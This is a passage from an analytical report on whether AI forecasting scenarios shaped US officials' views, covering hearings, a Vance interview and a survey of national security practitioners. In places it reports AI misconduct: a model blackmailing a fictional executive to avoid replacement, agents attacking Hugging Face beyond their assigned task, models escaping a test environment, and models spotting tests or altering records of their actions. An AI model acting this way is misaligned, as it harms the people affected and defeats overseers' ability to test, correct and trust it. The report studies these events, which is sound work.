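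Critics also found basic mistakes. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". One commenter welcomed the criticism and feared a standoff between two countries armed with AGI, but replied that people can see that AGI would matter enormously without understanding much of the technical detail. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify a race. The mistakes also make it unlikely that the recommendation was based on a careful technical forecast.

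Hyperdimensional raised deeper objections. It questioned whether AGI would resemble a bomb at all, or would be more like electricity, which every army depends on but which nobody would have developed through a Manhattan Project. Many of the military uses of AI in the commission's report, such as autonomous drones, probably do not need a general-purpose model. Hyperdimensional also suggested that the next generation of models would disappoint and that vast data centres might prove unnecessary. Models have improved a good deal since then, which weakens this part of the case, but the question about the bomb does not depend on how fast they improve.

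The newsletter's author guessed that some of the commissioners had inserted the idea to test the reaction. In early 2025, commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed it himself. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He also said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading, but he did not mention a scenario.

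Kuiken's argument is more like a planning scenario than a forecast. He asks what the United States should do if China turns out to be ahead, without claiming that it is. Planners often reason this way, and sensibly, but they normally compare several possible surprises before committing an open-ended sum to one. The argument is also hard to test, because a report from the agencies that China is behind would not reassure someone who already distrusts their warnings.

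The link to *Situational Awareness* is therefore moderate. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government AGI project, and few official bodies had proposed one before. Ivanka Trump, the president-elect's daughter, had also reposted his essay. But the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for anyone in Washington who wants a large, urgent programme, and Kuiken's own account does not depend on the essay.

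### The vice president's reading

The best example of an official acknowledging a scenario comes from an interview with JD Vance. On 15 May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later, Douthat's podcast released an interview with the vice president, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Near the end, Vance said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. He did not name the paper, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, published less than two months earlier.

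Vance had just described a future quite unlike the one in *AI 2027*. Douthat had asked how likely AI was to bring a profound economic revolution during the administration's term, and Vance answered with the example of bank tellers. People in the 1970s expected cash machines to put tellers out of work, he said, but there are now more tellers than before, doing somewhat different jobs. He expected truck drivers to be safer and better paid. When Douthat called this a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed.

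He worried instead that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to people, because a chatbot has no wants or needs of its own. He also said that the world could "very soon" have no cybersecurity, with bank accounts no longer safe and communications in space failing. This last fear resembles *AI 2027*, and right after describing it he mentioned having read the paper. But a vice president also receives intelligence briefings, so outsiders can't tell which source worried him.

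Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if the United States paused and China did not. The two endings of *AI 2027* depend on a similar decision, so he may have taken the problem from the story, but he may equally have had it in mind already.

People who wanted *AI 2027* to succeed disagreed about what this answer meant. Some thought it had failed completely, since its most powerful known reader saw a pause mainly as an advantage for China. Others thought it remarkable that he had considered a pause at all, given how American officials normally talk about China. Both sides were guessing at what he would have said two months earlier, so the interview shows only that he had read the scenario and did not adopt its economic forecast.

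Vance's other remarks are little help in judging whether *AI 2027* influenced him. He told The Blaze, a conservative news site, that the United States was probably 12 months to two years ahead of China in AI hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent, and that this was not very far. *AI 2027* puts the gap between the two countries' models at about six months, so he probably got his figure elsewhere. By September 2026 he was uneasy about the AI companies themselves. According to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), he told a Christian podcaster that a burial ceremony for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable. He could easily have felt this without reading a forecast of rapid progress.

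### The House hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing that many people in AI policy took as a turning point. Transformer, a weekly AI newsletter, reported in *Washington is waking up to AGI* that members had shown an understanding "unthinkable just months ago". No member or witness mentioned either scenario in the transcript, published as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), but several made claims central to both.

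Mark Beall, who had helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for commercial, military and political advantage, in which AI was a new tool in an old kind of rivalry. The second was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. He told the committee in writing that nobody could win this second race, only survive it.

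The distinction allowed Beall to recommend both competition and restraint. He wanted tighter controls on chips, faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and more American sales abroad. He also wanted a classified programme to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he would open a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limits, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. He said nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but described a "San Francisco consensus" that it might come before anyone was ready.

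Three members made remarks especially similar to the scenarios. Ritchie Torres called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Nathaniel Moran said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked where the United States should draw a red line for China. Beall said it should be drawn at systems that can build their own successors, and Moran agreed. Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its AI and create an independent actor the whole world would have to deal with.

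These claims are distinctive, especially Moran's, but the transcript also shows where members got some of their ideas. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and displayed a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted a bunker before releasing AGI. Neal Dunn worried about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and a witness at the hearing, had mentioned the experiment in his opening statement.

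Clark, whose company, Anthropic, sells the technology, also gave the only precise dates. In his opening statement he softened the company's earlier forecast, saying that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". When Darin LaHood asked him about state laws, he said the end of 2026 was "when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". He then spoke to Seth Moulton of "single-digit years", and later told Ro Khanna that powerful AI "arrives" at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He gave all four answers in under two hours, and officials could have left with different levels of confidence depending on which one they remembered.

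Thomas Mahnken, a specialist in defence strategy, told the committee that it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop and how people would adopt it. He did not see this uncertainty as a reason to slow down. He was more worried that the United States would hold itself back over imagined dangers, and he suspected that nobody in Beijing was having the same conversation about risk.

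Mahnken's exchange with Zach Nunn of Iowa shows how a claim about capability can turn into a claim about war. Nunn said that China had tested an "AI Commander" that could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute, and that anyone planning to invade Taiwan would want such a tool. He gave no evidence of the plans' quality, and software can produce many plans without producing one that would work in combat. Mahnken did not dispute the number. He said he worried most that Chinese leaders would deceive themselves about what AI could do for them, which might get them into a war without helping them win it. Nunn answered that Americans had to be just as clear-eyed about their own expectations, and cited his bill to require a government-wide AI strategy.

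Dusty Johnson told the witnesses at the hearing that their testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members. Politicians rarely describe a belief changing as it happens, and Johnson attributed the change to the witnesses. If the scenarios contributed, they did so through people such as Beall, and neither Beall nor Clark needed a published story to believe that AGI might be near.

Despite the fear in the committee room, Transformer noted, Congress seemed ready that same week to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium wanted to spare companies a patchwork of state laws while they competed with China. Clark cited his short timeline to argue that Congress should leave the states free to act if it could not produce a federal framework in time.

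### Kokotajlo before the Senate

On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, testified in person before a Senate subcommittee headed by Josh Hawley. He explained the scenario's ideas to officials directly, but his five-minute statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), never mentioned *AI 2027*. He introduced himself as a former OpenAI forecaster who now led a small research organisation.

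Kokotajlo argued mainly from an event in July 2026, when about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. He said that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task and did it anyway, although they had undergone some safety training and scored reasonably well on safety tests. If companies automated their research, he said, they would run swarms hundreds of times larger, and their staff would rely on the agents for every explanation of what the agents were doing, as a board of directors relies on its workforce. He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50 per cent.

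He also gave the senators three reasons why problems would become harder to notice. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test reveals less about how they behave elsewhere. Researchers have been able to follow much of a model's thinking by reading the text it writes while working on a problem, but he thought this was coming to an end. Models that are very good at hacking might also alter the records of their own actions. These points would matter to a defence ministry that relies on test results, even if his date for automated research was wrong by ten years.

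Kokotajlo asked for more transparency, since METR could investigate only one of several incidents and had six days on OpenAI's premises. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to spend far less of their computing power on AI research and development. He put the present share at around half and suggested 10 per cent as an example, a fivefold cut. If the companies' total computing power kept growing roughly threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated for leading models, 10 per cent of it would equal the amount they now use for this research after about 17 months. The proposal would gain time, and more of it if the companies also put the spare capacity into safety research.

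It is unclear how much of this the senators accepted. According to a viewer who summarised the hearing under Kokotajlo's post, Hawley wanted clear legal liability for companies whose AI causes harm. A senator could support holding a company liable for breaking into someone's computers, for example, without accepting any prediction about 2028. Kokotajlo considered liability necessary but not enough, because penalties come long after the harm and the reward for reaching AGI first is so large.

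### The record outside Washington

All of these cases are American, and there is little evidence from elsewhere. In Britain, documents released in June 2025 showed that Prime Minister Keir Starmer and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle had met many people from the AI industry. According to Transformer, Kyle had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. British ministers could therefore have heard the same expectations about AGI directly from the industry, without a published scenario. Transformer also reported that month on the European Union's draft code of practice for AI, but the item was about outside evaluation of models and the burden on companies, not a forecast.

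Chinese officials rarely discuss their reading in public, so if they never mentioned AI scenarios, that would be weak evidence that they hadn't read them. An expert interviewed in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* described the focus on AGI as American and China's approach as quite different. If that is right, the two governments could watch the same models improve and expect different things from them. But this is an outsider's judgement about a secretive government, and Chinese leaders could change their minds without announcing it.

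The American record is unusually easy to search because Congress publishes transcripts and cabinet members give hour-long podcast interviews. The contrast with other countries may partly reflect where officials talk in public.

### Telling scenarios from events

A false prediction found only in one scenario can help show whether officials drew on it. In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026, which did not happen. An official who had predicted this would almost certainly have got it from the story, directly or at second hand, but nobody at the House hearing predicted it. Krishnamoorthi claimed in June 2025 that China was already making an "all-out push" for AGI, a year before China's leaders commit themselves in the story. His claim is closer to what Helberg had told Reuters.

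The result is only weak evidence against the scenarios' influence, since people tend to remember the gist of a story and forget its details. Dates are more useful evidence. The table lists some of the beliefs officials expressed and what else could have led to them.

| Belief | Where it appeared | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| The United States must reach AGI before China | The commission, November 2024 | Long-standing rivalry with China; company forecasts |
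| A pause might hand the lead to China | Vance, May 2025 | The same rivalry; lobbying against regulation |
| AI will soon do its own research | Moran, June 2025 | AI companies and advocacy groups |
| People could lose control of AI | Tokuda and Krishnamoorthi, June 2025 | Laboratory experiments; warnings from scientists; films |
| AI agents have already attacked a company without orders | Kokotajlo to the Senate, September 2026 | The Hugging Face attack |

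The first four beliefs were in circulation at least a year before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused them. The scenarios may have contributed, but so may other causes. Transformer pointed out that Washington had already had a wave of concern about advanced AI in spring 2023, before *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* existed. In early 2025, Ben Buchanan, who had been the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, appeared on the podcast episode *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. The host introduced him as someone no AI company was paying to say that the technology was coming. Buchanan left the White House after *Situational Awareness* appeared but before *AI 2027* did.

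The release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek also had an effect. At the House hearing, Beall called it "our Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice-chair, had told Axios a few months earlier that the timing of the news was "really quite helpful", because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. He already wanted action against China, and the release gave him a better argument for it. A scenario could also help an official argue for a policy he already supports without changing what he believes.

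The argument from harm that had already occurred appeared only in 2026. When Dunn asked in June 2025 whether he should worry about the blackmail experiment, Clark said no, because companies were doing this research and publishing it. That answer would have been difficult to give in September 2026. Mallaby, in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, described a month in which everything had gone "into overdrive" and began his list with OpenAI's admission that two of its models had escaped from a test environment.

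Company leaders changed their public position in the same period. Kokotajlo told the senators that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and complained that they had not yet done so. More than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories signed an open letter about this. A senator who became alarmed that September had heard about a real attack, a plea from the industry and the testimony of a scenario's author within a few weeks, so it is impossible to tell from public statements how much each contributed to the alarm.

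*AI 2027* may still have influenced who explained the attack to the senators in September 2026. It made Kokotajlo well known, and a Senate subcommittee is more likely to invite a well-known forecaster. Another witness might have presented the attack as an ordinary security failure with an ordinary remedy.

### Racing and slowing down

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to guard its secrets and reach superintelligence first, and the commission recommended a race. Kokotajlo has asked the government to slow the companies down. After reading Kokotajlo's scenario, Vance saw China as a reason to doubt that a pause was possible. They all believe AI could become extremely powerful, though Vance expects the economy to change slowly, and they reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

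Both scenarios give readers reason to fear that a rival will build superintelligence first and that nobody will be able to control it. An earlier forecast date makes both fears more urgent. A reader who already strongly fears China will probably take a forecast of AGI by 2027 as a reason to hurry, and one who distrusts the technology as a reason to stop. The scenario may well make each of them more certain of what they already thought.

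Some critics believe that the texts mostly push readers towards racing, whatever their authors intended. A speaker on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* argued that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* help to create the race they describe. This is plausible, because an American who reads that China will race has a reason to start, and the American response then gives Chinese readers a reason too. But the commission's report could have the same effect with no scenario behind it. American officials were also thinking about a race with China before 2024, which counts against the claim that they needed a story to start.

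Others blamed the way people put the choice to officials. They argued that a pause will always lose if the alternative is a race against China. Beall tried to avoid this by separating the competition for trade and military power from the danger of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's solution was to leave China out of his five-minute Senate statement and describe a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies that the American government can regulate. A senator who shared Vance's worry would still have wanted to know what China would do in the meantime. Kokotajlo's group had offered an answer two months earlier in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a deal with Beijing.

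## What surveys show officials believe

Politicians who talk about AI at hearings and on podcasts choose their words for an audience. A confidential survey can also reach the less visible people who brief them and draft their policies. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, ran what it believes is the first such survey in national security. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people more than 70 questions and collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July, over a year after *AI 2027* appeared.

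### Who answered

Of the 111, 87 per cent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of these current and former officials had worked at the Department of Defense, and a third in the Executive Office of the President. Some were retired generals or former under secretaries.

The report calls the respondents a cross-section of the American national security establishment, which overstates how representative they are. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, took suggestions from participants and paid $150 for a completed survey. About 93 per cent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The authors acknowledge that people who consider AI important are probably overrepresented. Surveying more people recruited this way would make the results more precise but would not remove that bias, although the foreword suggests that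 the size of the sample guards against it.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. In October 2025 it had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Nothing suggests that the group influenced the answers, and IST's authors take sole responsibility for the analysis. But a funder's interests can affect which questions get asked, and this survey has several about catastrophe and loss of control. All respondents were based in the United States, so the survey is weak evidence of what officials elsewhere believe.

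### When they expect AGI

The survey described an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of its arrival. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2032. Sixty-three per cent of respondents put the 50 per cent chance at 2032 or earlier, and 80 per cent put it at 2035 or earlier.

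The median date respondents gave for the step from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, and the median gap between the two was five years. Twenty respondents said this step would never happen.

Seventeen people gave dates that contradicted one another, such as a later year for a 10 per cent chance than for a 50 per cent chance. Two more apparently entered theirs in reverse order. About one in six respondents therefore had trouble giving a forecast in this form, although nearly all of them worked on AI. The researchers kept the middle dates of all nineteen, but those dates may be rough guesses.

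The low response rate also leaves the views of most invitees unknown. If all 111 respondents answered the question, about 70 of them expected AGI by 2032. The share among all 350 invitees would be 20 per cent if the other 239 all expected it later, and 88 per cent if they all expected it by then. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey data cannot narrow the range.

### Why other groups give other dates

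The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its standing panel at almost the same time. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median AI expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two relevant questions. In March 2026, the forecast for the more demanding one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, was September 2032. By late July it was October 2032, and the forecast for the question about "weakly general" AI was August 2028.

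| Who answered | What has to happen | Middle date |
|---|---|---|
| National security practitioners | AI has human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |
| AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that an affordable commercial system outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, general AI | One system passes a hard Turing test, assembles a model car and reaches set scores in knowledge and coding | October 2032 |
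| Metaculus users, weakly general AI | One system passes an easier set of tests | August 2028 |

The institute's panel was judging a much more demanding milestone than IST's respondents. To count as AGI for the panel, a system must outperform the professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A very expensive model inside a laboratory could meet IST's description but not this one. More than half of the panel must also agree that AGI exists, so a forecaster may add some years to allow for sceptical colleagues to be persuaded. By contrast, a credible statement from the developer can be enough for weakly general AI, according to Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested*.

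The panel's middle date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. If the other 20 per cent is included, AGI becomes as likely as not by about 2057, based on a rough interpolation from the experts' quartiles. That widens the gap between the experts and the practitioners from 18 years to 25.

No one has asked a single group to forecast when AI will meet each definition, so it is hard to tell how much the wording matters. The forecasts for the two Metaculus questions, which probably attract many of the same users, are about four years apart. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for two descriptions of machines replacing human work were 69 years apart. Definitions could therefore explain the whole gap between the practitioners and the experts or only a small part of it.

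The experts' answers to a more concrete question suggest that they really are more cautious. The institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, and the median expert said 2030. While the survey was still open, METR reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could already manage tasks of three hours and six minutes. If that length doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the experts apparently expected a marked slowdown.

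Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that their respondents' dates were close to those of the "professional forecasting community". They cited Metaculus' question on weakly general AI, whose date is about four years before 2032, and the AI Futures Project's model. According to the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original version of that model predicted when an Automated Coder would arrive, which is a narrower achievement than AGI. They left out the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, although two of the survey's four authors work there.

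The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*. If some respondents got their expectations from it, their agreement with the group would not be independent evidence for the date.

### Losing control

Respondents disagreed much more about whether people would stay in control of AI. The median estimate was a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher. Respondents also disagreed on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system. Thirty-nine per cent were confident that such signs would come, 39 per cent were sceptical, and only 5 per cent were very confident.

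Some of the spread may come from the wording, since AI outside human control could mean an agent that breaks out of a test environment for an afternoon or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. Many respondents apparently had something short of disaster in mind. Only 26 per cent put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10 per cent or more, even though that question covered a much longer period. A majority put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent.

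The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) estimated the chance of a far larger AI-related catastrophe by 2050, one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Their median estimate was 1 per cent if AI progress is slow and 5 per cent if it is rapid. The practitioners' most common answer for the smaller catastrophe was between 1 and 5 per cent, so they do not seem more alarmed than the experts, although they expect AGI far sooner.

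IST's most striking finding is that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is 34 people, because only 56 gave usable answers to both questions. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, so they may not have thought the risk exceeded their limit. The other 25, or 45 per cent of the 56, clearly placed it higher. IST nevertheless attributes this view to "most experts" in a heading in the report's appendix.

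Speakers at the survey's launch event made its findings sound even stronger. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) compiles remarks from the event. Tkeshelashvili told the audience that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though at least half of them had put the chance at one in three or lower. An adviser from Johns Hopkins said that 70 per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. In the report, 33 per cent thought so, and another 37 per cent expected it within two to three years. Only 25 people answered that section. An official who heard about the survey at its launch could easily have thought respondents were more alarmed than they were.

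None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions in IST's survey was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its task in cyberspace. Nearly half said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. The survey closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain the respondents' worry about control, and the same people might be more worried now.

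### What they expect AI to do for the military

The respondents' greatest military worry was that AI would speed up operations beyond commanders' control, and 62 per cent placed this among their top three. Weapons that kill without human authorisation ranked second, and a rival's AI eroding American superiority ranked third. On average, they ranked two dangers that American systems could create above the danger of falling behind. But everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top.

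Almost all respondents expected AI to be useful. Seventy-three per cent chose cyber defence as one of the main military opportunities and 61 per cent chose intelligence analysis, while only 2 per cent saw no significant opportunity. They were much less willing to give AI authority. Ninety-six per cent wanted people to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 56 per cent wanted a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Half of the 42 who answered the nuclear questions thought the risks of adding current or near-term AI to nuclear command systems outweighed the benefits. They worried most about wrong recommendations and about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

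In the cybersecurity group, 92 per cent also believed that AI agents can now find software vulnerabilities by themselves, and 82 per cent that they match human experts at specific cyber tasks. Yet one respondent complained that AI companies' models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today". Both judgments may be right, since a model that is excellent at finding flaws in code can still be unreliable when working with a ministry's incomplete and incompatible data.

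When respondents explained what would help or hinder the armed forces in adopting AI, they mostly wrote about institutions. They most often mentioned a workforce that understands AI, which the government lacks. Many thought data limited adoption more than computing power did, because the military keeps its data in separate systems that cannot exchange it. About a quarter of the answers on obstacles blamed slow procurement, and others blamed leaders who would not reorganise or tolerate failed experiments. A more capable model would not remove most of these obstacles. A planner could therefore accept 2032 as the date for AGI and still expect the armed forces to wait years for a system they can rely on.

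Respondents answered an open question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. They most often complained that colleagues underestimate the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others also saw the opposite error. One thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. An organisation that makes both mistakes could buy tools that don't work yet and fail to prepare for better ones. The question invited criticism, though, and specialists in any subject tend to think their colleagues are behind.

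Respondents who expected AGI soon did not, as a group, want to race towards it. Between speed and safety, 38 per cent wanted a balance, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Only 10 per cent would prioritise developing systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Several preferred information-sharing with companies over a "Manhattan Project", which they feared would make the government more dependent on a few firms. These views are quite different from what the US-China commission recommended in 2024.

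### Earlier surveys of officials

Researchers had surveyed other officials before the scenarios appeared. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT came out. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and the share who wanted the government to regulate it rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Among Republicans, support for regulation rose from 43 to 68 per cent.

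Asking the same questions before and after an event at least shows that opinion moved. Hatz and colleagues still could not rule out other influences during that year, and officials could try ChatGPT for themselves. Over half of the local officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a great-power war. People with such weak opinions may be easier to persuade than IST's specialists, most of whom had probably thought about AI for years.

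Surveys of British MPs gave similar results. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), conducted by YouGov, 44 per cent of MPs felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reported on a separate YouGov survey of more than 100 MPs, in which 67 per cent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. Trust in particular uses doesn't measure expectations about capability, because an MP could distrust AI-generated content whether they expected AGI in two years or in fifty.

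### Where the beliefs came from

IST's published results do not show where respondents got their views, or whether they had read *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. The local officials, and the MPs surveyed in 2023, answered before either scenario existed. The surveys therefore cannot show that a scenario changed any official's mind. IST's results show that by mid-2026 many well-placed Americans expected AGI within about six years, but the scenarios could have had a large influence on that view or none.

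The median date of 2032 is weak evidence of whether the scenarios influenced respondents. It is several years later than the events in either scenario, so respondents as a group had not simply adopted 2027. But it is close to Lifland's median of 2031 from when *AI 2027* came out. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had brought its dates forward in recent years. Over four years, the average estimate on Metaculus fell from 50 years away to five years away. An official who followed the general discussion could therefore have reached 2032 without reading a scenario.

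The respondents' comments suggest that industry influences officials' beliefs more than the scenarios do. Several said that the government lacks the expertise to evaluate AI and relies on companies' claims. One wrote that policymakers were "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". A few thought companies manipulated the definition of AGI to attract investment. Some said that their own forecast timelines had shortened in recent months as new capabilities arrived faster. The scenarios may still influence officials indirectly, through companies that repeat their ideas.

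Personal contact may also matter. ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, described its work with Parliament in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group says progress became easier once 40 to 50 lawmakers supported it, because they introduced its campaigners to colleagues. This is a campaign's account of its own success, and a lawmaker may sign a statement without having any particular date in mind. But an official persuaded by a colleague might name that colleague as the source of the belief, even if the colleague got it from a scenario.

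A future survey could ask officials which scenarios they have read, when they read them and what they expected beforehand, but their memories of earlier expectations would be unreliable. It would be better to survey the same officials twice and check whether those who read a new scenario in between changed their predicted dates more than the others did. Officials who choose to read a scenario may still differ from those who don't, so researchers would have to assign the reading at random to measure its effect.

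## What experiments and exercises show about scenarios and judgment

Experimenters can measure how a story affects its readers by giving different texts to similar groups and comparing their answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman did this with political forecasts in 1982, and many of their subjects were professional forecasters.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

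In July of that year, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations would happen that year.

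The second event cannot be more probable than the first, since any year with both an invasion and a diplomatic break is a year with a diplomatic break. Yet the group that read about Poland gave an average of 0.47 per cent, and the other group gave 0.14 per cent. (Both are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.)

The effect was smaller for other questions. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone who imagines such a fall already has a price rise in mind, so mentioning it adds little. In a separate test with 245 Canadian students, the estimated chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America was 2.2 per cent, while the estimate for an equally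 deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California was 3.1 per cent.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to people starting from an easier question. It is hard to estimate the probability that an invasion and a diplomatic break will both happen, but fairly easy to see that an invasion would probably cause a break. The forecasters may have started from the probability of a break given an invasion, which is much higher, and not lowered it enough.

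A more charitable explanation is that forecasters who saw only the diplomatic question may never have thought of Poland. In that case, the others learned something useful from the story, and the mistake was the 0.14 per cent estimate. The experiment cannot settle this because it shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. An official who has never considered that AI might speed up AI research could likewise be right to raise an estimate after reading *AI 2027*. But it would be a mistake to consider the full story, including the theft and cyberattacks, more probable than the claim alone that AI research will speed up.

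The size of the effect does not carry over to AI. The average estimates in these tests were all below 4 per cent, and a reader who already gives AGI by 2030 a 40 per cent chance cannot triple that estimate.

### Five safe steps

A chain of events can be improbable even when each event makes the next one likely. Suppose a ministry receives a briefing that contains the following invented story.

| Step | Chance if all earlier steps have happened | Chance that the whole story has held so far |
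|---|---|---|
| AI companies automate most of their programming | 80% | 80% |
| AI research doubles in speed as a result | 80% | 64% |
| A rival state steals the leading model | 80% | 51% |
| The rival gives the model to its cyber forces | 80% | 41% |
| Those forces shut down the ministry's network | 80% | 33% |

The steps don't have to be independent for this calculation, because each 80 per cent is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. A reader who gets to the last line and asks whether the rival would attack may well answer "80 per cent", which is correct for the last step but far too high for the whole story.

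The ministry could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that its network faces only a 33 per cent risk. Even if the scenario fails at some step, criminals or another state may shut down the network another way. If that happens in a fifth of the cases where the scenario fails, the total risk is about 46 per cent. Because the same outcome can happen in ways the scenario doesn't describe, showing that the scenario is improbable doesn't show that the outcome is improbable.

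Rewording the question can reduce this kind of error. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it can't be larger than the first. When another class was asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, 25 per cent made the mistake. A third class also estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55, and only 11 per cent made it. A ministry could similarly ask its staff in how many of 100 possible futures each step of a scenario happens, though futures may be harder to count than men in a survey.

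### One scenario or several

Organisations that use planning scenarios usually use more than one. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) compared how one scenario and several affected experts advising on real decisions. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that had to choose which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next thirty years. The agencies invited owners of freight companies, transport executives, government planners and others who knew the region.

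In the first two workshops, each expert began by recommending for or against about fifteen investments and saying how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to different scenarios, giving each group a similar mix of employers. Each group spent the morning on its own scenario, watching a video made for it, discussing what the region would need in that future, and voting on which investments would be useful and which wasteful. The experts then answered the original questions again. After lunch, they all saw every scenario, heard how the other groups had voted, and answered a third time.

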